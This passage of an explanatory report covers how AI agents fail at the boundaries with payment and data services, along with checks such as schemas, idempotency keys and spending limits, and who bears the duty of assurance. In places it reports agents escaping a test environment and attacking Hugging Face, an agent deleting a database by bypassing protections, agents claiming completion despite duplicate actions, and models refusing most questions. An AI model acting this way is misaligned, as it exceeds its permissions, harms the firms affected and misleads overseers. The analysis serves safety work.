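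The practices of high-reliability organisations are harder to transfer to AI agents, because they depend on people who are present and paying attention. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on these organisations for principles that could guide agent design, starting with their preoccupation with failure, which an agent lacks if it sees a fault and doesn't report it.

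The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Perrow thought that society should redesign or abandon some technologies that make such accidents inevitable, but the commentary argues that society may accept accidents that do little enough damage and that people can learn from. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet and led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies.

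That argument holds only if small accidents come before large ones and someone produces a usable account of the small ones. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, and learned who it was only because OpenAI disclosed it.

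## Checks that can be built at the boundary

Ordinary code outside the model can catch many boundary faults. Engineers developed most of these checks long before AI agents existed, and each one covers only some faults. The refund agent shows what they can and cannot do:

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and version checks | The agent sends a field that the payment service no longer accepts | The service accepts the field but now reads the amount as cents |
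| Reading back after a write | The service confirms a refund but never saves it | The refund is still waiting in a queue when the agent looks |
| A unique number for each request | The harness resends a refund that already went through | The agent sends the wrong refund once |
| Comparing what leaves with what entered | The shop pays 1,000 refunds on 900 returns | The order record and the refund contain the same wrong price |
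| Staged release | A fault spoils one refund in ten during a small trial | A fault appears only when thousands of customers use the system |
| Delayed deletion | Staff notice the next morning that a database is gone | The deletion happens by a route that the delay does not cover |
| Hard limits | The agent tries to refund $8,000 for headphones | The agent refunds $100 for an $80 purchase |

### Rejecting requests that do not fit

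A schema check compares each request with the service's schema. A version check compares the interface version named in the request with the one the service is running, so it helps only if the service's owner changes the version number whenever the behavior changes. A mismatch in either check produces an explicit error, which an agent can try to repair, as agents did in the experiments on interface drift.

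Many public services lack even the schema check. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech, tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces programs use to search databases of genes, scientific papers and the like. The researchers sent each API an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered one, and two or three with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. On the NCBI gene database, for example, someone might write "organism=human" instead of the correct "human[orgn]".

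Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for all records, with the status code for success. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the right answer. iNaturalist, a wildlife database, came closest, returning 18,185 instead of 11,212. The other five APIs returned an error.

The researchers also tested requests for more records per page than an API allowed. Six of the 14 APIs they could test this way returned fewer records without an error. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one way. These failures occurred only when the request contained a mistake, but outdated documentation makes such mistakes likely.

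Agents given slightly wrong documentation for nine of these APIs reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. When the harness rejected any parameter not on the API's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. Each rejection listed the allowed parameters, so the agents could usually correct the request.

This schema check catches only invalid parameter names. In another test, the documentation gave the right name for iNaturalist's date filter but the wrong date format. Even with the check in place, the API ignored the date, and every answer was wrong.

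### SilentGuard and the count identity

The same paper's main system, SilentGuard, tests whether a result could be correct. It does so with invariants, such as this one for counts:

**N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)**

The number of records that match "A and B" plus the number that match "A and not B" should equal the number that match A. Suppose 120 records match A, and 30 of those also match B. A working API returns 30 for the first query and 90 for the second, which add up to 120. If the API ignores B, it returns 120 for both. The first 120 would have looked normal on its own, but the two results add up to 240 instead of 120, which proves the fault.

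SilentGuard's harness sends the extra queries itself and repeats the test for every condition in the request. If a count fails the test, the harness retries the original request once. After a second failure, it removes the number and tells the agent not to guess. It also rejects any final answer containing a count that has not passed the test. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

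The researchers tested this on 36 questions about an invented catalog of 400 records, with six types of silent fault and seven open-weight models:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
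| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings but usually gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain made a large difference when there was evidence of a fault, but without that evidence it had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

In another experiment, a separate model judged each result. When the judge could see the extra queries and the harness blocked the results it distrusted, 6.1% of answers were wrong. When the judge could not see the queries, blocking still left 70.8% wrong, because a wrong count can be well-formed and show no sign of the error. When the judge could see the queries but the harness passed on its verdict only as advice, 71.2% were wrong.

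Stronger models had the same problem. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without a guard and 0.5% with SilentGuard. Sol's unguarded rate was 89.4%, higher than any open-weight model's. A warning alone reduced Sol's rate to 11.3%, but Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. A firm that relies on warnings would therefore have to retest them whenever it changed models. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may respond differently.

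When the researchers told these three models to run the count test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But correct answers on tasks with no fault also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused most questions. When SilentGuard ran the test instead, 98.1% were correct.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by not answering. When a fault was present, it answered 2.4% of tasks correctly, down from 16.4% without a guard. If a quarter of tasks have a fault, SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. An unguarded agent answers 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would give about 35 fewer right answers and about 200 fewer wrong ones. This is a good trade if a wrong answer starts a payment, but a poor one if a person will check every answer anyway.

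A guard requires two extra queries for each condition in a request. With a guard, a faulty run took 18.9 seconds on average instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as much text. The cost could be considerable on a service that charges per query.

SilentGuard also misses any fault that keeps the invariant true. Suppose a search for batch 1 also matches batches 10 to 19. Of 120 records, 30 belong to batch 1 and 20 belong to batches 10 to 19. The API returns 50 for "batch 1" and 70 for "not batch 1", which still add up to 120. On six new types of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the system, SilentGuard cut wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors came from faults that its test could not detect.

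The test can also fail when the original count was right, because the API cannot process "not" or because the database changed between the two queries.

The researchers also tried having the harness repair counts instead of withholding them. This worked well on the faults they had designed it for, with 57.3% of answers correct. In 216 tests with the new faults, however, it returned 102 wrong counts and labeled 49 of them as verified, so a user could not have told those 49 from correct answers.

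Not every operation has such an invariant. The researchers read the documentation of 13 public APIs and judged that 61 of 84 operations allowed an exact test. Those 61 include none of the five that write data, the operations a refund agent depends on most.

### Reading back and retrying safely

After a write, the obvious check is to read the record back. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes such a check for an agent that records an invoice. The check confirms that the row exists and also compares the invoice number and the amount, because the service could save the row without the amount. It can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because many databases take time to show a new record.

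Reading back is also how an agent can decide whether to retry a request that got no answer. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 runs of simulated tasks, such as charging customers and announcing software releases. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate:

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
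|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked before retrying, which solved the lost reply case. But if the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the agent sent a second one, and both took effect. In the last case, the agent received no error, so it had no reason to check.

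Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. If a refund request times out, it has either been lost or will take effect after a delay of *d* minutes. Until that delay ends, the records look the same in both cases. An agent that always completes lost refunds must resend at some point, say within *T* minutes. If *d* is longer than *T*, the agent will also resend when the original request is only late, and the customer will get two refunds.

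If the agent knew the longest possible delay, it could wait that long before checking. When every late request took 90 seconds and the rule was to wait two minutes before checking, the action happened exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

A better remedy is to give each request a unique number, called an idempotency key. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. In Li's simulation, only two of the 11 kinds of write that needed this protection accepted a key at first. When all 11 did, the agents attached keys in 98% of runs and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates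 came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. A harness that assigns the key itself would prevent both mistakes.

A key prevents a repeated action only while the service stores it. The framework in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores keys for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later would repeat the action. It also builds each key from selected details of the request. If those details don't distinguish two genuine $20 refunds to the same customer, the service will treat the second as a duplicate and won't send it.

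Automatic retries without keys do harm. When Li's harness resent failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In the SilentGuard tests, sending every call twice led to 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 under SilentGuard.

An unreliable check can be worse than none. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of unprotected writes when they could look up the result, but only 13% when they could not. Without a lookup, they asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened, in 87% of cases. A promise of protection can also increase duplicates. When the harness told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry, the model asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

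### Comparing what leaves with what entered

One check is to compare two records that should agree, which accountants call reconciliation. Knight Capital did not compare the orders entering its router with the orders leaving it. The refund shop could compare the refunds its payment service has paid with the returns its warehouse has received.

The comparison has to use records that the agent did not write. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported that it had completed the task. Li found the duplicates by counting every action in the services' own records. This count included charges that an agent had made twice and then refunded, which would not have shown up in the final balance.

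A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which record is wrong, as the Post Office's mistaken corrections showed.

Reconciliation also finds a wrong payment only after it has gone out, so its value depends on how often it runs. At the earlier rate of three wrong $80 refunds a minute, as much as $345,600 could go out before a nightly comparison found the error. A comparison every five minutes would limit the total to about $1,200, if it could also stop the agent.

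### Staged release and delayed deletion

In a staged release, a firm tries a change on a small share of its work and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. A larger trial is more likely to reveal a fault. Suppose a new version of the refund agent makes four mistakes in every 1,000 refunds. The chance that a trial of 100 refunds shows no mistake is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. With 1,000 refunds, it is about 2%. Even a long trial may miss faults that appear only under heavy traffic, such as the one that sent TSB's customers to the wrong data centre.

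The firm also needs a way back, and the old version has to be safe to return to, which Knight's was not.

A related safeguard is to show a person the complete list of proposed changes before any takes effect. Railway's dashboard does this and lets users discard individual changes before applying the rest. Abdelwahab acknowledges that PocketOS's agent bypassed such protections. A safeguard in the dashboard can't stop requests that don't go through the dashboard, so the check has to be in the service itself, where every request arrives.

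Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes. A 48-hour delay protects customers who notice the loss in time, which is likely for a live booking system but less likely for an archive that staff open once a month. The protection also depends on how the data is deleted. A forum reply to docrocket-mad called that user's loss and the PocketOS deletion "very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent deleted a whole volume through Railway's own system, whereas docrocket-mad used a command inside the database.

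### Limits that stop an action

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made a mistake entering the order and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of this but did not stop the remaining $189 billion, which went to a trading algorithm that was to sell it in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

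The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2024 notice on the case describes two kinds of limit: hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The firm had no hard block on a basket's total value, although its New York desk did, and such a block would have stopped the whole order. Its hard block on each stock in a basket was set at $2 billion, 34 times the value of the entire intended order. The firm later lowered that limit to $250 million.

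People were also supposed to monitor alerts, but one monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and a team covering for absent colleagues did not react to 284 alerts about orders above the maximum size. The firm had tested its systems separately and never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

A hard limit works only if someone sets it near the normal range. It needs to cover totals as well as single actions. A $200 limit would stop an $8,000 refund but let through any number of wrong $100 refunds, so the shop also needs a limit on how much the agent can pay out in an hour.

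### When human approval becomes routine

The soft blocks at Citigroup amounted to a request for human approval. The order set off 711 alerts, 646 of them for soft blocks. A single window showed the alerts 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling through the rest.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

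Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting this check as a replacement for manual approval. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so developers on their own systems may be more careful. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quick to approve from the start. Still, a refusal rate of 5% leaves little protection, and it is consistent with other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

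People do read some requests closely. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and describe what the agent intends to do, so users have more reason to read them and more to object to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Even careful reviewers miss silent faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the tests provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the mistake.

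A visible failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Frequent use of AI agents did not make people better at finding mistakes, but skill in the programming language did.

Better information can help reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines actions that are harmless alone but complete a forbidden sequence. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant history. A summary of the action's consequences seemed to help further, though by an uncertain amount, and reviewers who saw it also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. A confident but wrong summary could mislead them. In *Overseeing Agents Without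 Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them more accurate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that each request should show whether the user can undo the action.

The timing of approval also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked a single confirmation at the end of a task, because by then an early error may have affected every later step.

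The refund shop could therefore let the agent handle ordinary refunds within its limits and send a clerk only the unusual ones, such as a second refund on the same order or a payment that may or may not have gone through. A clerk with ten of these a day has time to look into each one. But the clerk needs access to the payment service's records, because a clerk who sees only the order record that misled the agent would probably approve the same wrong refund.

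## Who should have to show that the whole system is safe

Someone has to set up the refund agent's limits, checks and human reviews, and show that they are good enough. Safety engineers use the word "assurance" for the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Five parties could have the duty to produce it.

### Five places for the duty

| Place | In the refund | Can see | Can change | Lacks |
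|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | How the model behaves in tests and across many customers | The model | Knowledge of the shop's tools, permissions and records |
| Integrator | The firm that connected the model to the shop's systems | Tool descriptions, credentials and the harness | The same things | A view inside the model, and often the results after launch |
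| Operating firm | The shop | Refunds, complaints and losses | The agent's limits, and whether it runs at all | A view inside its suppliers' systems |
| Keeper of the shared system | The payment service | Every request from every customer's agent | What the service accepts, delays or refuses | The reason for a request |
| Independent auditor or supervisor | An outside reviewer or a regulator | Whatever the others have to disclose | An auditor can withhold approval, and a supervisor may be able to order repairs | Daily presence, and often access |

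A model developer can correct a weakness once for all its customers. For example, it can test whether the model uses credentials it happens to find, and train it not to. But it cannot know that one shop's payment service has switched from dollars to cents. Its updates can also disrupt a system that was working. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy paper on AI agents in finance, warns that an agent may behave differently after a supplier updates a model without notice. It recommends contracts that cover updates, with new tests after each one.

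The integrator sees both sides of the boundary, so it is the most likely to notice an outdated tool description, but it has little power over the companies on either side. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form.

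The operating firm decides what the agent is for, keeps the savings and can switch it off. Banks usually divide checking among three "lines of defense": the staff who build and run a system, a separate risk department, and internal auditors. IBM Promontory, which sells advice on such arrangements, recommends that the risk department monitor agents continuously and confirm that each can reach only the tools it needs. These arrangements can fail under pressure, as TSB's did when executives asked the risk department to end its oversight.

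The operator of a shared system can protect customers from agents it has never tested. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way whichever model sends the request. But the operator of a payment service cannot tell whether a shop owes a customer $80, and a refund limit that suits a headphone shop would block a car dealer's refunds.

An auditor or supervisor does not need the launch to happen on time, and can compare one firm with another. But it mostly sees documents prepared by others, and it often arrives late. Regulators fined TSB in 2022, four years after customers lost access to their accounts. The firm also usually pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to challenge the firm too hard.

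### Leveson's argument for the whole system

None of the five sees the whole arrangement, and Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety exists only at that level. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that arises from how the parts interact. An engineer can examine a valve in an industrial plant and find out whether it is reliable, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. On this view, calling a model safe is likewise incomplete without describing the system around it.

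Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces a constraint, such as the shop's rule of "no refund without a return". Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a reasonably accurate model of how it works. The payment service can act on every refund but has no model of what the shop owes. An auditor may understand the process well but cannot act on it while it is running.

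She also developed a method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Applied to the refund agent, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The shop names the losses it wants to prevent, such as paying money it does not owe.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what. The shop sets the limits, the agent requests refunds, the payment service moves the money, and each of them receives some feedback.
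3. For each action, it asks four questions. Could the agent fail to pay a refund that is due? Could it pay one that is not due? Could it pay at the wrong time, such as before the headphones arrive? Could it stop too soon or carry on too long?
4. It looks for ways each of these could happen, including ways that involve no broken part.

The last step could reveal how a slow reply leads to duplicate refunds, which neither team would find by testing its own program.

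The main objection is that whole systems are too large and change too often for anyone to certify. TSB's platform involved 85 firms besides SABIS. Even the firm that converts currencies for the shop's payment service has its own suppliers, so it is unclear where the system ends. Any certificate could be out of date after the next model update. Testing parts is also cheaper, because one set of tests on a payment service benefits thousands of shops, while every shop uses a different combination of tools.

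Leveson addresses the problem of size with STPA, which starts from the losses and works down, so it does not need a complete list of parts. On the problem of change, she argues that organisations tend to drift toward greater risk as people adapt to pressure, so they must keep checking their assumptions for as long as the system runs. A single certificate is therefore not enough, and a small shop may not be able to afford the continuing checks.

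The objection is strongest against a certificate covering everything an agent might do. A narrower claim is easier to support. If the payment service pays out at most $500 an hour on the agent's requests, the agent can lose the shop at most $24,000 in a 48-hour weekend, whichever model it runs on. That claim still holds after a model update, but not if someone discovers a second route to the money that has no limit, like Railway's old endpoint. A useful assurance would therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed.

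Leveson has also warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. TSB's 972-page readiness memo is consistent with this. Paying someone to look for reasons not to launch might have been more useful.

### Few audits have examined whole AI systems

Auditors in aerospace have checked how parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s. For AI, such audits are rare. In their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 on audits that looked beyond the model to how a system's parts or surroundings fit together. They sorted the places where such audits happen into three sites:

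| Site | An audit in a hospital | An equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one AI system | Whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format | Whether the order price reaches the model in dollars or cents |
| Between an AI system and its environment | How physicians use the system's advice when deciding whom to treat first | How clerks handle the cases that the agent sends them |
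| Between two or more AI systems | How one model's patient summaries affect another model's predictions | How a supplier's agent and the shop's agent affect each other |

Most of the documents (65.5%) proposed or described a method without applying an existing one. Together they offered more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities. The most common was technical performance, which appeared in 69.0% of documents. Only three qualities were specific to integration: compatibility between parts (10.3%), completeness (8.6%), and clear authority over decisions (6.9%). One study that set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma measured only how well their models performed.

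The review also cites a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues of measures meant to make AI more responsible, in which 57.3% targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. The count shows that researchers have focused on models, which they can test much more easily because they don't need a shop, a payment service or any customers. It doesn't show whether 3% is too little, since one good test of a full system might be worth many tests of a model.

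Davis and colleagues compare these audits with three conditions that aerospace audits meet. Auditors are independent, they follow an established standard, and they test for a fault at the level where it occurs, which means testing the whole system for faults that arise there. The 58 documents met the third condition because the researchers had selected them for it, but most did not meet the other two. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

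Limited access was a large part of the problem. The drug company AstraZeneca relied on partners for data and models, which limited what it and its auditors could examine. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to the rest. Secrecy is an avoidable obstacle, since an international program for medical devices gives regulators full access to the systems they audit.

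The researchers searched for documents in November 2024, before most of the agents described earlier existed, and they left out technical standards. Only 5.2% of the documents concerned finance. Practice may have improved since, but a government that required whole-system audits now would find little agreement on what an auditor should check.

### How existing rules assign the duty

Lawmakers and regulators have already put parts of the duty in different places:

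| Rule | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker that sends orders to the market | Took effect in 2011 |
| UK operational resilience rules | Financial firms, and suppliers the Treasury designates as critical | Firms had until March 31, 2025 to comply fully, and the supplier rules took effect that January |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms, with direct oversight of critical technology suppliers | Has applied since January 17, 2025 |
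| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, and "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems | Model developers' duties have applied since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay |
| US model risk guidance | Banks | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable, and excludes AI agents |
| White House deadlines | Six AI companies | Voluntary, with dates of December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |

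The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as mistaken and duplicate orders. It must keep direct control of these checks and cannot rely on a customer's promise that the customer's software is safe. The rule applies regardless of why an order is wrong, so it works the same way for an old order router and an AI agent.

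The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the firm's controls comply. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the certificate signed by Knight's chief executive was inadequate because it stated that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. Certification makes a named person answerable, which gives them a reason to ask for evidence. The certificate is not itself evidence that the controls comply, as Knight's unconnected $2 million limit showed.

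This approach is easiest to copy where every action passes through one point. The refund shop, for example, could enforce its limits at the payment service. It is harder to copy for a coding agent with access to a developer's whole computer, because no single checkpoint covers all the ways the agent could cause harm.

UK rules require banks and certain other financial firms to identify their most important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable. Each firm has to show that it can stay within these tolerances even if a supplier causes the disruption, and it remains responsible for any service it outsources. Regulators supervise a supplier directly only if the Treasury designates it as critical. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any suppliers.

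The EU's rules, often called DORA, also leave responsibility with the financial firm, which must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must let the firm and its regulators inspect and audit the supplier. Such rights could have helped TSB, which had no direct contracts with most of the firms that built its platform. In November 2025, European authorities placed 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, under direct oversight by designating them as critical.

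These rules come closer than the others to covering a whole arrangement, but they mainly address disruption, and an agent that pays the wrong refunds is still running. An impact tolerance measured in hours of lost service would not capture a silent failure. IBM Promontory similarly says that contingency plans need to cover an agent that is available but behaving incorrectly.

The EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation about what the model can and cannot do. The "provider" of a high-risk system, often the integrator, must manage its risks, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. The "deployer", usually the operating firm, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give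 the provider the information it needs.

On paper this covers most of the five places. But the main duties apply only to uses that the law classes as high-risk, which include deciding whether a person qualifies for credit but not refunds or share trading. Davis and colleagues add that it is unclear how much integrators have to modify a model before they take on legal duties, and that they may be responsible for failures in technology they barely control. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit decisions.

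American banks have long had detailed guidance on checking the statistical models they use. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, asks for much of what a whole-system review would need. It calls for independent experts to challenge a model's assumptions, and for banks to validate products they buy from suppliers and consider how several models might fail together. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

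A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it. It would therefore cover neither a bank's refund agent nor the simple program that passes the agent its prices. Even for the models the guidance covers, a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, general duties still apply, and a bank remains liable for unsafe practices. The agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI agents.

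The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November. Its framework (OCC, 2026) helps examiners assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework ranks risk by the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This principle is sensible given what happened at Knight, where the router was not intelligent.

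The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of super intelligence has sixteen components, including testing, suppliers, internal audit, and a bank's ability to contain a failure. It also covers a bank's role in running a system that others share. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that resilience plans may cover outside agents that use the bank's channels. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. An examiner can ask a bank how it tested an agent, but the framework itself does not require the bank to test it.

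Supervisors' powers are also in dispute. In August 2026, two federal agencies issued a joint final rule on unsafe practices and formal criticisms of banks, which the OCC (2026) presented as a way to focus on the most serious risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make such criticism harder to issue, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to put AI agents under closer control. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

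On December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by December 31. By then, the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce internal controls. Minimum standards are to be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

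One aim of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor at a developer could test whether a model uses a stray access token it finds. The auditor could not find the token that PocketOS had left in a file, or know that the token could delete a database. The commitments may well make models safer, but somebody else would still have to provide most of the evidence about any particular use.

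### When many firms depend on one model

Even if every operating firm assures its own agent, nobody may be watching for a fault that affects all of them. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine this problem. Both are Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity. They begin with one firm and adapt the formula that banks use for losses on loans:

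**Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius**

The blast radius is how much the agent can affect. A firm can reduce all three factors for its own agent, for example by limiting the refunds the agent can pay. The difficulty arises when many firms' agents run on the same model.

Suppose 100 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any month. If the failures are independent, an average of one shop fails each month, and the chance that all 100 fail together is practically zero. Suppose instead that the failures come from a fault in a model all the shops use. The average is still one failure a month, but now all 100 shops fail together in one month out of every 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99. A payment company could cover one shop's losses fairly easily, but perhaps not the losses of all 100 at once.

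A simple formula shows why adding more firms does not help. If each of *N* firms has its own independent risk with variance σ², and they all share a risk with variance *c*², then:

**Variance of the average loss = σ²/*N* + *c*²**

Variance measures how far losses spread around their average. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the shared term stays the same. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the average loss in the worst cases, which never falls below a fixed level however many agents there are. Separating firms' systems can stop a failure from spreading between them, but it can't stop a failure that starts in all of them at once.

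They also argue that firms will spend too little on prevention, because each firm pays the full cost of its precautions while some of the benefit goes to others that a spreading failure would have harmed. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because monitoring alone cannot remove the shared risk. No individual shop can do this, but a supervisor could, and the EU's registers of suppliers would help it see how many firms depend on the same developer.

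The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it does not show how large the shared risk is. Its argument that monitoring cannot prevent irreversible harm also depends on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action. Engineers can sometimes make interception possible, as Railway did when it delayed deletions.

Using models from several developers may also protect less than the number of developers suggests. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, models from three companies all sold their shares after the same fake press release. Requiring firms to use different models could make failures less likely to coincide, but it could also push some firms onto weaker models, which would raise the average number of failures. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for large banks' trading agents, whose failures could affect the whole market, but probably not for agents that handle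 shop refunds.

The same reasoning applies to shared systems without AI. A fault in one storage device closed the Tokyo Stock Exchange to every broker. A failure in a payment service that a thousand shops use could also affect all of them, so the service's operator has to provide more evidence of safety than any one shop could reasonably ask for.

### What assurance could have caught in four cases

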